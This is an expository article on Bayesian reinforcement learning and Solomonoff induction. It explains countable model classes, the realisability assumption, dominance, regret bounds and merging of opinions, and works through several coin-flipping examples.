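# Countable model classes and the realisability assumption in Bayesian reinforcement learning and Solomonoff induction

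## How a Bayesian agent represents an unknown world

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidate descriptions of its world, gives each one a probability, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Most theorems about such agents assume realisability, which means that the list includes the true description of the world. Researchers usually also assume that the list is countable, which means that its entries can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends.

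The same assumption underlies Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The learner observes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one, but takes no actions. Prediction is a simpler case of the agent's problem, and one set of definitions covers both.

### Histories, policies and environments

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. The usual setup, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also adopt, allows only finitely many actions and observations and keeps every reward between 0 and 1. The history h is the complete record so far:

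h = a₁o₁r₁ a₂o₂r₂ … aₜoₜrₜ

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is everything the robot has received or sent out.

Two rules produce the history between them. A policy π gives a probability for each action after each history, written π(a | h), where the bar means "given". An environment ν gives a probability for each observation and reward after each history and action, written ν(o, r | h, a). When ν is only a candidate in the agent's head, the literature often calls it a world-model. The letter μ stands for the true environment, the one that really produces the observations. To get the probability of a whole history, multiply the factors step by step:

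P(h) = π(a₁) · ν(o₁, r₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) · ν(o₂, r₂ | h₁, a₂) · …

Here h₁ is the history after the first step.

This definition does not limit how much of the past can matter. Textbook reinforcement learning mostly works with Markov decision processes, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation (the "state") and the latest action. Algorithms for that setting typically rely on visiting every state many times and averaging the outcomes. They cannot do this in the general setting, where an environment may respond to something the agent did ten thousand steps ago. Only the entire history is sure to include everything relevant to the agent's situation, and it never repeats because it grows at every step. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same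 state twice, and that if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe before may not be safe now. The agent therefore needs models that let it apply what it learned in one situation to others.

Mistakes may also be permanent. Much of the standard theory assumes ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to where it was. Video games have this property because a player who loses can start again. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot recover, and Leike points out that it cannot learn from the experience either. A situation that permanently lowers the reward an agent can obtain is called a trap, and the general definition of an environment allows any number of traps.

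### The value of a policy

An agent that lives forever could collect an infinite total of reward, which would make policies hard to compare. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each step count a little less than the one before. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is the expected discounted reward from the next step onwards:

V(π, ν; h) = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + … | h ]

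E is the average over everything that could happen if the agent follows π and the world behaves as ν describes. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of exactly 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps account for 99 per cent of the weight.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, each of which locks behind it. The left door leads to a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. The right door leads to a reward of 1 for three steps and then 0 forever, whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the left door is worth 0.5 and the right door 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so the agent goes left. With γ = 0.5, the right door is worth 0.875, so the agent knowingly chooses the trap. The discount factor is part of the agent's objective, and a short-sighted agent may rate a trap highly even with perfect knowledge of the world.

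If the agent knew μ, it would have nothing to learn. It would only have to find the policy with the highest value in μ, which is a planning problem and possibly a very hard one. The Bayesian approach is for the case where μ is unknown.

### Prior, posterior and mixture

The agent's list of world-models is its model class, M. Before any data arrive, the agent gives each model ν in M a prior weight w(ν), which is greater than zero, and the weights add up to 1. Write ν(h) for the probability that ν gives to all the observations and rewards in h, taking the actions in h as they come. The mixture ξ is the weighted average of the models:

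ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h), summed over every ν in M

After the history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight into a posterior weight:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

A model gains weight when it assigned the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned them a lower one. The policy does not appear in the formula. One could start from P(h), the probability of the whole history including the agent's own actions, but the policy's factors would then appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, as *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) notes. The agent therefore learns about the world from what it receives after acting, not from the fact that it chose a certain action.

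For the next step, the mixture's prediction is the average of the models' predictions under the current posterior weights:

ξ(o, r | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(o, r | h, a)

This has the same form as any other environment: it takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for what comes next. So the value formula applies to ξ as well, and the value of a policy in the mixture works out as the posterior-weighted average of its values in the separate models:

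V(π, ξ; h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν; h)

A policy that maximises this quantity is Bayes-optimal. It is the best policy according to the agent's beliefs, but may not be the best one in μ.

In the two-door example with γ = 0.9, the agent may be unsure what lies behind the right door. In one model, the door leads to the trap and has value 0.271. In the other, it gives a reward of 1 at every step and has value 1. If the second model has weight p, the right door's value in the mixture is p + 0.271(1 − p), which exceeds the left door's value of 0.5 when p is above about 0.31. The agent chooses only once, using its current weights, so later evidence cannot correct a mistake. A poor prior can therefore determine the outcome here, whereas in a world without traps it may only delay the agent.

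*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) observes that a straightforward Bayesian update has to go through every model in the class each time new experience arrives, so a rich class requires a lot of computation even when it is finite. The theory mostly sets this requirement aside and describes what an agent could learn with unlimited computation.

### One update by hand

Suppose an agent has no choices to make and only watches someone repeatedly flip one of three coins. The coins land heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the agent does not know which one it is watching. Its model class has one member for each coin, and it gives each a prior weight of 1/3. The flips come up heads, heads, tails.

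Each model gives this sequence a probability, which comes from multiplying three numbers:

- 0.3 coin: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063
- 0.5 coin: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125
- 0.7 coin: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147

The mixture's probability is the average of the three, 0.335 / 3, or about 0.112. Since the prior weights are equal, each posterior weight is simply the model's own number divided by 0.335. The 0.3 coin ends with 0.188, the fair coin with 0.373 and the 0.7 coin with 0.439. For the next flip the mixture gives heads a probability of

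0.188 × 0.3 + 0.373 × 0.5 + 0.439 × 0.7 ≈ 0.550

Updating one flip at a time leads to the same place:

| Flips so far | Weight of 0.3 coin | Weight of 0.5 coin | Weight of 0.7 coin | Mixture's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| heads | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.553 |
| heads, heads | 0.108 | 0.301 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.188 | 0.373 | 0.439 | 0.550 |

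The mixture's heads probability of 0.55 is a weighted average of the three coins' probabilities, and none of the coins has that value. After three flips the weight is still spread across the coins, and the leading coin is only slightly ahead of the fair coin. The single tail offset much of the evidence from the two heads.

Suppose the agent had given the 0.7 coin a prior weight of zero. Each update multiplies the old weight by some factor, so the weight would stay at zero even after a thousand heads in a row. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, reports that ruling out a true hypothesis in this way is informally called "Bayes Hell". The standard precaution is to give every model in the class a positive weight, but a true model outside the class is still ruled out.

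### A list of every computable world

To learn about an unknown world, the agent needs a far longer list than the three coins. The theory usually includes on it every world that a computer could simulate.

A set is countable if its members can be listed one after another so that each appears at some finite position. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not, because any list of them leaves some out. An agent can give every model in an infinite list a positive weight and still have the weights sum to 1, for example by giving the first model 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on.

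Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call a sequence computable if some Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited time and memory) outputs it. The endless decimal digits of pi are an example. In the simplest case, a computable environment is a program that takes the agent's actions one at a time and outputs an observation and a reward after each. If the environment involves chance, the program instead calculates the probabilities of the possible observations and rewards. Every program is a finite string of zeros and ones, and finite strings can be listed, shortest first. So there are countably many computable environments, and a single Bayesian agent can give every one of them a positive weight.

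Solomonoff's prior sets those weights by program length. If a universal computer, one that can run any program, is fed random bits from a fair coin, the probability that it reads a given n-bit program is 2^(−n). Solomonoff's probability for a string of symbols is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output begins with that string. Equivalently, as Leike explains, the prior is a mixture in which each model ν has a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The exact class of models is slightly wider than the computable worlds. Every world on the list gets a nonzero weight, but a model that needs ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. No program can compute the prior exactly.

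Combining this prior with the value function gives AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence without limits on computation. After each history, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture ξ, whose weights come from Solomonoff's prior, extended to environments that respond to actions. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress that AIXI places few restrictions on the world, which need not be Markov, ergodic or unchanging over time. They also explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Like the prior, AIXI is incomputable, so anything that runs on a real machine can at most approximate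 it.

Even this enormous class is still a list, and researchers differ on how strong an assumption it is that μ is on it. Leike calls it rather weak, provided the class is large enough, and Cohen and Hutter call it "innocuous" for a class of this size. Aslanides calls it the only strong assumption in the setup. Some of the difference comes from which class each has in mind, since the assumption is strong for three coins and much weaker for all computable worlds. The assumption matters in either case. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) remarks that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is in their class. The agent with three coin models has the true one if the coin on the table lands heads with probability 0.7, but not if the probability is 0.6, and updating cannot add the missing model.

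## What realisability means and what it proves about prediction

Realisability is the assumption that the true environment μ is in the model class M and therefore has a prior weight w(μ) greater than zero. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe it as the true environment having at least some probability in the prior. Any positive weight is enough, even one in a billion. The agent does not have to know which model is true.

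The assumption is easiest to study in pure prediction, where a history is just a string of symbols x = x₁x₂…xₙ. The results also apply to an agent with a given policy, because a policy and an environment together assign a probability to every history.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse with it

The condition closest to realisability is dominance. The mixture dominates μ if there is a constant c > 0 such that ξ(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every finite string x. In other words, the mixture never gives an outcome less than a fixed fraction of its true probability. Realisability implies dominance, and the proof takes one line. The mixture is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(x), none of them negative, so a single term cannot be larger than the whole sum:

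ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), for every model ν in M and every string x

Setting ν = μ gives dominance with c = w(μ). Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, calls this inequality the central ingredient in the proof that Solomonoff's predictor converges, and almost all the results below follow from it.

Dominance can also hold without realisability. Take the earlier agent with its three equally weighted coin models. Suppose somebody secretly picks the 0.3 coin or the 0.7 coin at random and then flips it for ever. As a distribution over whole sequences, this two-stage process is not one of the agent's three models. But the mixture still gives every string at least 2/3 of the probability that the process gives it, so any proof that needs only dominance still works. (Game theorists speak of a "grain of truth", a phrase that some authors use for dominance and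 others for realisability.)

Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than dominance. The true environment μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ if every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. The mixture can assign far too little probability to an event that can happen, but it can't assign zero. Dominance implies absolute continuity, since μ(A) can be at most ξ(A)/c. Leike gives an example where the converse fails. A coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail and is fair afterwards, while a forecaster treats it as fair throughout. The forecaster's probability for a run of t heads is (3/4)^t times the true one. This ratio is about 0.056 after ten heads and keeps shrinking towards zero, so no constant c works for all strings. Absolute continuity still holds, because a tail eventually turns up with probability 1 and the forecaster is exactly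 right from then on.

The events in this definition must include claims about the infinite future, such as "in the long run at least half the flips are heads". A coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and one that lands heads with probability 2/3 both give every finite string a positive probability, so any finite data possible under one is also possible under the other. But the long-run claim has probability 0 under the first coin and 1 under the second.

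*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) and QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* both sometimes use "dominates" to mean absolute continuity, which can confuse readers.

Assuming that nature drew μ at random from the agent's own prior is much stronger than assuming realisability. If nature did so, the data follow the mixture ξ, and the agent's probabilities are correct for anyone who does not know the result of the draw. Average-case claims rely on this assumption, including the claim that AIXI is optimal on average over its own prior, which Demski and Garrabrant call fairly trivial because it is close to the definition of AIXI. Realisability does not restrict how μ was chosen. If the person at the table chooses the 0.7 coin every time, the agent with a weight of 1/3 on that coin still satisfies realisability.

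Dominance implies that an event with probability ε under the mixture ξ has probability at most ε/w(μ) under the true environment μ. If w(μ) is 1/8, a failure with probability 1/1000 under ξ has a true probability of at most 1/125. If w(μ) is 2^(−100), the bound is at least 1, and therefore useless, unless ε is below about 10^(−30). But an event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ, however small the positive weight w(μ) is. This is why so many theorems in this field hold "with probability 1" and so few give useful numerical bounds.

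In worst-case analysis, which has no prior, realisability just means that the truth is in the class. In a Bayesian setting, some researchers also take it to mean that the error bounds depend on w(μ), the prior weight on the truth, and are tighter when that weight is larger. If the class merely contains the truth, with w(μ) > 0, the bound can be finite but far too large to be useful.

### A bound that holds on every sequence

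The first consequence of the dominance inequality concerns log loss, a standard way of scoring probability forecasts, and requires no assumption about the process that generates the data. A forecaster who gives probability p to the symbol that then appears loses log₂(1/p) bits. A forecast of 1/2 loses one bit, a forecast of 1/4 loses two, and a forecast of 1 loses none.

Losses add up over a sequence, while the probabilities behind them multiply. The product of the successive forecasts is the probability of the whole string, so the mixture's total loss on x is log₂(1/ξ(x)), and a model's total loss is log₂(1/ν(x)). The difference between them is the mixture's extra loss, or regret, relative to ν:

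regret = log₂( ν(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ log₂( 1 / w(ν) )

The last step uses dominance again. Sterkenburg states the bound for every model in the class and every finite sequence. A model with prior weight 1/8 can beat the mixture by at most 3 bits in total, however long the sequence is. A model with weight 2^(−100) can beat it by at most 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

For the three coins, the limit is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. After heads, heads, tails, the mixture has lost 3.16 bits in all, and the comparison looks like this:

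| Model | Model's total loss (bits) | Mixture's extra loss (bits) | Posterior weight ÷ prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 coin | 3.99 | −0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 coin | 3.00 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 coin | 2.77 | 0.40 | 1.32 |

The last column shows why the bound exists. By Bayes' rule, ν(x)/ξ(x) equals the posterior weight of ν divided by its prior weight, so the regret is the logarithm of that ratio. Whenever a model out-predicts the mixture, its weight rises in proportion, but the weight cannot exceed 1, which limits the regret. Demski and Garrabrant describe the models as experts and the weights as trust. Once an expert's weight reaches 1, the agent copies its forecasts and can lose nothing more relative to it.

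The bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose some model in the class assigns probability 1 to every symbol that actually appears, so its loss is zero. Whenever the symbol the mixture rated most probable is wrong, the symbol that did appear had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss. The mixture can therefore make at most three wrong guesses in total if the perfect model started with weight 1/8, and at most 100 if it started with weight 2^(−100).

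These guarantees are relative to the class, and every model in the class may predict badly. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails forever. The fair coin is the best of the three models and loses one bit per flip. The mixture's predictions approach those of the fair coin, so it also loses about one bit per flip, and its total loss never exceeds the fair coin's by more than 1.58 bits. A model that predicted the alternation would lose nothing. Low regret therefore shows that no model in the class would have done much better, but the mixture may still predict badly.

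Demski and Garrabrant conclude from this that, under log loss, one can read Solomonoff's prior as a guarantee of predicting nearly as well as any computable predictor. People often read the prior as an assumption that the world is computable, but the guarantee holds whatever the world is like.

### Where the assumption does its work

The step from "not much worse than the models" to "close to the truth" requires the assumption that M contains μ, the true distribution that generates the data. Under this assumption, Hutter gives the proof in a few steps.

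Start with a single time step. Given the past, the mixture's average extra loss relative to μ is

d = Σ μ(a | past) · ln( μ(a | past) / ξ(a | past) ), summed over the possible next symbols a

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true forecast and the mixture's. It is in nats rather than bits because the logarithm is natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two forecasts agree. The mixture may predict a particular sequence better than μ does, but it cannot do so on average when μ generates the data.

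Now add up these divergences over the first n steps and take the expectation E over everything that μ might produce. As before, the logarithms combine into one:

E[ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ] = E[ ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ] ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) )

The right-hand side does not contain n, so it bounds the total over an infinite future. The last link is Pinsker's inequality, a general fact about probability distributions. It implies that d is at least as large as the squared differences between the two forecasts, summed over the possible symbols. Therefore:

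total expected squared prediction error ≤ ln( 1 / w(μ) )

When there are only two symbols, the errors in their probabilities are equal in size, so the squared error in the probability of heads alone adds up to at most half the bound for both symbols together. Solomonoff proved the bound in this form in 1978 for his own prior.

The argument assumes realisability when it replaces w(ν) with w(μ). The regret bound holds for every model ν in the class, so it holds for the true model μ if μ is in the class. If μ is missing, w(μ) is zero, ln(1/w(μ)) is infinite, and the inequality gives no information. Strictly speaking, the proof needs only dominance, so it still works in the example where a person secretly picks one of two coins.

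For w(μ) = 1/8, the total is at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats. For a 100-bit model with weight 2^(−100), it is at most 100 × 0.693, or about 69 nats. The second weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^29, but the bound is only 33 times larger. With two symbols, the expected sum of squared forecast errors is at most half the bound, which is 1.04 for the first model and 34.7 for the second. Each forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to that sum. The expected number of such forecasts, over all time, is therefore at most 104 for the first model and about 3,470 for the second. The chance of more than ten times that many is at most one in ten.

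A sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the mixture's forecasts converge to the true ones with probability 1 under μ. Convergence can fail on some sequences, but μ gives those sequences a total probability of zero. Hutter gives an example with two models, one giving a 1 the probability 1/4 and the other 3/4. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the mixture's probability of a 1 alternates forever between 1/2 and 3/8. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because both models give that infinite sequence probability zero.

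One can restate the result in terms of wrong guesses. Suppose the coin is the 0.7 coin, with prior weight 1/3. Someone who knows this always guesses heads and is wrong on 30 per cent of flips. Leike proves a bound for cases where the true probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 1/2. By this bound, the mixture makes at most ln 3 / 0.2, or about 5.5, more wrong guesses in expectation than that person over infinitely many flips. When the true probabilities come close to 1/2, the general guarantee is looser, and the excess can grow with the square root of the number of errors the informed person makes.

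### The true model keeps its weight

Misleading data can lower the posterior weight of the true model, but Cohen and Hutter show that, with probability 1, the weight does not go to zero. To prove this, they consider the inverse of the weight, z = 1/w(μ | x), which would grow without limit if the weight went to zero.

Take the 0.7 coin again. Its weight starts at 1/3, so z = 3. If the first flip is heads, the weight rises to 0.467 and z falls to 2.14. If it is tails, the weight falls to 0.2 and z rises to 5. Since the coin really does land heads with probability 0.7, the expected value of z after the flip is

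0.7 × 2.14 + 0.3 × 5 = 3

which is exactly where it started. This is no accident of the numbers. When the next symbol is a, Bayes' rule multiplies z by ξ(a | x)/μ(a | x). Averaging under μ weights each case by μ(a | x), which cancels the denominator, and the mixture's probabilities that remain add up to 1. (If μ rules out a symbol that ξ allows, they add up to less, and z falls on average.)

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as the wealth of a gambler playing a fair game. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1. So z stays finite, and the weight of the true model stays above some positive number. By a related inequality, the chance that the true model's weight ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value is at most one in a hundred.

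The argument uses realisability twice. It requires the expectation to be under μ, the distribution of the real data, and z to start at a finite value, which means w(μ) > 0. The argument does not apply to false models, and in the three-coin example the weights of the two wrong coins go to zero.

### Agreement about the whole future

The squared-error bound is about the next symbol. An agent that plans ahead needs more, because it has to judge what will happen over many steps. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the relevant theorem in 1962. It measures how far apart two forecasts of the entire future are by their total variation distance, which is the largest disagreement about the probability of any single event:

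D = the largest value of | ξ(A | past) − μ(A | past) | over all events A

If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, then D goes to zero with probability 1 under μ, and the two forecasts are said to merge. Realisability implies dominance, which implies absolute continuity, so the mixture merges with every model in its class when that model is true.

This is a far stronger kind of agreement. After heads, heads, tails, the three-coin mixture gives heads a probability of 0.55 on the next flip when the truth is 0.7, an error of 0.15. But the true coin has a posterior weight of only 0.439, so the mixture assigns probability 0.561 to the long-run share of heads being 0.3 or 0.5. The true probability of that is zero, and D is 0.561.

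The proof ties in with the martingale argument. QuantEcon works with the ratio of the two probabilities of the data so far, which for a mixture is the posterior weight of μ divided by its prior weight. Write W for the present posterior weight of μ and W∞ for the value it will finally settle at. In these terms, the lecture's formula for the distance becomes

D = (expected size of the change from W to W∞, according to ξ) / 2W

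If ξ and μ still assigned different probabilities to some event, learning whether it happens would shift W, the weight of μ. The agent should therefore expect its weights to move when the difference is large. But W is bounded and is also a martingale under the agent's own beliefs, so it converges and the numerator goes to zero. The denominator stays away from zero because the true model keeps its weight, so D goes to zero.

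Leike applies the theorem to an old puzzle about induction: whether someone who looks at ravens one at a time can learn that all ravens are black, when infinitely many always remain unchecked. Merging covers claims about the infinite future, so if the true world contains only black ravens and is in the class, the mixture's probability that all ravens are black converges to 1.

Absolute continuity is also close to the weakest assumption that guarantees merging of opinions, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) contains a proof that it is essentially necessary. As with a zero prior weight, if ξ gives an event probability zero, no finite amount of data will change that, even though the event's true probability may approach 1. In an example from QuantEcon's lecture, a learner spreads its prior smoothly over the uncountable class of all possible coin biases, and the coin's actual bias is 0.65.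 The event "the share of heads tends to 0.65" then has prior probability zero, so the theorem does not apply, even though the learner's next-flip forecasts do converge to 0.65.

### What convergence leaves open

An agent's predictions can merge with μ without the agent finding out which model is true. Cohen and Hutter use a result that, with probability 1, each model in the class either merges with μ or has its weight tend to zero. They add that the limits of the weights sum to 1, so in an infinite class the weight does not keep drifting towards models further down the list. But several models may keep some weight in the limit, so the weight of the true model may not tend to 1.

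In an example of Hutter's, the probability of a 1 at step t is 1/(2t³) under the true model and 1/(2t²) under a rival, and the symbol is otherwise 0. The true process has a probability of about 0.45 of never producing a 1, and the rival gives that outcome a probability of about 0.36. If the two models start with equal weights and only zeros appear, the true model's weight converges to about 0.56, so no number of zeros is enough to identify it as the true one.

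The same example shows a weakness in measuring error by the difference between probabilities. Both models' probabilities of a 1 go to zero, so the difference between the mixture's forecast and the true probability also goes to zero, but their ratio does not go to 1. At step 1,000 the mixture gives a 1 about 440 times its true probability, and this factor keeps growing in proportion to t. Hutter proves that the ratio does converge to 1 for the symbols that occur. For a rare event that has not yet happened, the estimate may be wrong by an ever larger factor, which could matter a good deal if the event is harmful.

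The theorems also give no time after which the predictions are good. Suppose the truth is "zeros for a million steps, then ones", with prior weight 1/1024, and the only other model that fits the early data is "zeros for ever", with weight 1/2. The two models agree for a million steps, so their weights stay in the same proportion. At the next step the mixture gives the true symbol a probability of 1/513 and loses nine bits. This is within its ten-bit bound, and would be even if the change came after a billion steps. A long record of good predictions therefore does not show that the large errors are over.

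Hutter corrects a standard textbook's claim that the expected squared error under Solomonoff's prior falls faster than 1/t. The claim would follow if the error shrank steadily, but errors can come in increasingly rare spikes and still have a finite sum. Leike notes that even on a computable sequence, the probability Solomonoff's predictor assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. This is because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so worlds that change at those time steps become negligible only very slowly.

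When an agent acts, its data depend on its policy, so convergence is guaranteed only for predictions of what follows the actions it actually takes. Cohen and Hutter therefore state their result for predictions about the agent's own policy. Suppose the agent in the two-door example gives a weight of only 0.2 to the model in which no trap lies behind the right door, and so goes left. Both models agree about everything behind the left door, so the weights never change. If there is in fact no trap behind the right door, the agent has the true model in its class and predicts every observation perfectly, but still assigns probability 0.8 to a trap there.

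## Why the class of models is countable

The prediction bounds contain the term ln(1/w(μ)), so they are useful only if the true environment has a positive prior weight. In any prior, only countably many models can have positive weight. At most n models can have a weight of 1/n or more, because n + 1 such weights would add up to more than 1. Every positive weight is at least 1/n for some whole number n. We can therefore list any model with weight 1 first, then those with 1/2 or more, then those with 1/3 or more, and so on. Each stage adds finitely many models, so every model with positive weight gets a place on the list.

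There are uncountably many possible environments. Even those that ignore the agent and output a fixed infinite binary sequence are uncountable, for the same reason that the real numbers are. Every prior therefore gives weight zero to all but countably many environments, so a class in which every model has positive weight must be countable.

The alternative is to spread the prior smoothly over an uncountable class, so that ranges of models have positive probability but each single model has probability zero. Realisability then fails in the strict sense, because w(μ) = 0 whichever model μ is true. A coin of unknown bias can test how much this matters for prediction.

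### A coin of any bias

The bias p, the probability of heads, can be any real number between 0 and 1, so there are uncountably many possible coins. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for this problem is to predict heads with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

after k heads in n flips. After heads, heads, tails this gives 3/5. Laplace applied it to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for five thousand years. The rule puts the chance that it will not at about one in 1.8 million.

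Laplace's rule is a Bayesian mixture over all the coins, with the prior spread evenly from 0 to 1. Averaging p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) over every p gives the mixture's probability for a particular string x with k heads:

ξ(x) = 1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, k))

Here C(n, k) is the number of strings of length n with k heads. A coin gives all of these strings the same probability, which can be at most 1/C(n, k), so ξ(x) is at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that any given coin assigns to x. This bound is weaker than dominance because its constant shrinks as the data grow. The mixture's extra log loss relative to any given coin is therefore at most log₂(n + 1) bits, even though every coin has prior weight zero.

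On average the extra loss is only about half of that, and grows like ½ log₂ n. After n flips we can estimate the bias to within roughly 1/√n, so the data can distinguish about √n biases, and specifying one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. No other predictor can do much better on every coin. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) gives the best achievable total for coins as about ½ log n + 1.

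A countable mixture can do nearly as well without containing the true coin. Suppose the list contains only biases with finitely many decimal places. The ten one-place decimals from 0.0 to 0.9 share a weight of 1/2, the hundred two-place decimals share 1/6, the thousand three-place decimals share 1/12, and so on, with 1/(m(m + 1)) for m places. If the true bias is p, then for every bias q on the list,

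expected extra loss after n flips ≤ log₂(1/w(q)) + n · h(p, q)

where h(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a single flip, in bits. Suppose p is 1/√2, or 0.70710…, which is irrational and so not on the list. The model 0.7 has a weight of 1/20 and costs 4.3 bits at the start, plus 0.00017 bits per flip for being slightly wrong. Over a million flips the second cost reaches 174 bits, but by then 0.707 gives a better bound. It costs 13.6 bits at the start and only 0.04 bits over the whole million.

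| True bias | Flips | Laplace's rule, expected extra loss (bits) | Decimal mixture, upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 1,000,000 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.70710… | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.70710… | 1,000,000 | 9.1 | 13.6 |

If the true bias is on the list, the total loss stays below a constant. Otherwise it grows only logarithmically, so the loss per flip still goes to zero. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the true bias to be on the list.

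Merging is the convergence of forecasts about the whole future. QuantEcon's example of a smooth prior over biases showed that next-flip forecasts can converge without merging. No predictor can merge with every coin, as Ryabko (2009) proves in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* with the same counting argument as above. To merge with the coin of bias p, a predictor must give positive probability to the event "the share of heads tends to p". These events exclude one another, so only countably many can have positive probability. A countable prior's failure to merge with every coin is therefore no reason to prefer a smooth prior.

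### If any predictor works, a countable mixture works

Ryabko's main theorems extend the coin example to any set M of processes, where a process is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next symbol after any string. M can be uncountable and need not have any structure. If some predictor ρ predicts every process in M, then some mixture of countably many processes in M, with positive weights, also predicts every process in M.

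This holds for two meanings of "predicts". The strong sense is merging, in which the total variation distance goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak sense, the expected average Kullback–Leibler divergence goes to zero:

E[ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ] / n → 0

with dₜ and E as before, but for any predictor in place of the mixture. The weak sense concerns only the next symbol, and it averages over time as well as over the data. A predictor may go on making large errors for ever and still satisfy it, as long as the errors become rare enough.

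The proof for total variation is short. Each process μ in M has a set of sequences that has probability 1 under μ and positive probability under ρ, and on which the ratio of the two probabilities converges to a positive number. We first pick a process whose set has nearly the largest probability under ρ. At each later step, we pick a process whose set adds nearly as much new probability under ρ as possible. The total probability is 1, so the amount that a further process can add must shrink to zero. After countably many picks, the chosen sets cover the set of every process in M, except for a part with probability zero under ρ. The mixture can give the chosen processes any positive weights.

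In the weak sense, the choice of weights can matter. Suppose model k outputs k zeros and then only ones, and the true process, which is not on the list, outputs only zeros. After n zeros, the mixture's probability for the data is the total weight of the models with k ≥ n. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², this total shrinks like 1/n, and the mixture has lost about 11 bits after a thousand symbols. If the weights are 2^(−k), it has lost 999 bits, nearly one bit per symbol, which is about as bad as guessing. If the true process had been on the list with positive weight under both choices, the difference between the two losses would have been bounded by a constant.

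The 2009 theorem applies only if some predictor's average error goes to zero on every process in M. Ryabko (2016) removed this condition in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, so the result also covers cases where even the best predictor keeps making errors, such as a coin whose bias changes at unpredictable times. The 2019 book adds a bound for finite data. For any class M and any predictor ρ, there is a countable mixture over M whose expected total loss after n symbols exceeds that of ρ by at most 8 log₂ n bits plus smaller terms, for every process in M and every n. For a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. No constant bounds the gap for every class, since Ryabko also constructs a class for which it grows without limit, though perhaps very slowly.

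These theorems do not provide an algorithm for finding the mixture, and some classes have no good predictor. If M contains every fixed sequence of zeros and ones, then for any predictor there is a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor assigns lower probability. The predictor's loss on that sequence is at least one bit per symbol.

### When the truth may lie outside the class

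So far the data have come from a process in M. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases*, compares this with two problems in which they need not. All three ask for a single predictor:

- **Realisable:** predict every process in M.
- **Non-realisable:** predict every process that at least one member of M predicts.
- **Fully agnostic:** on any process whatever, do at least as well in the long run as every member of M.

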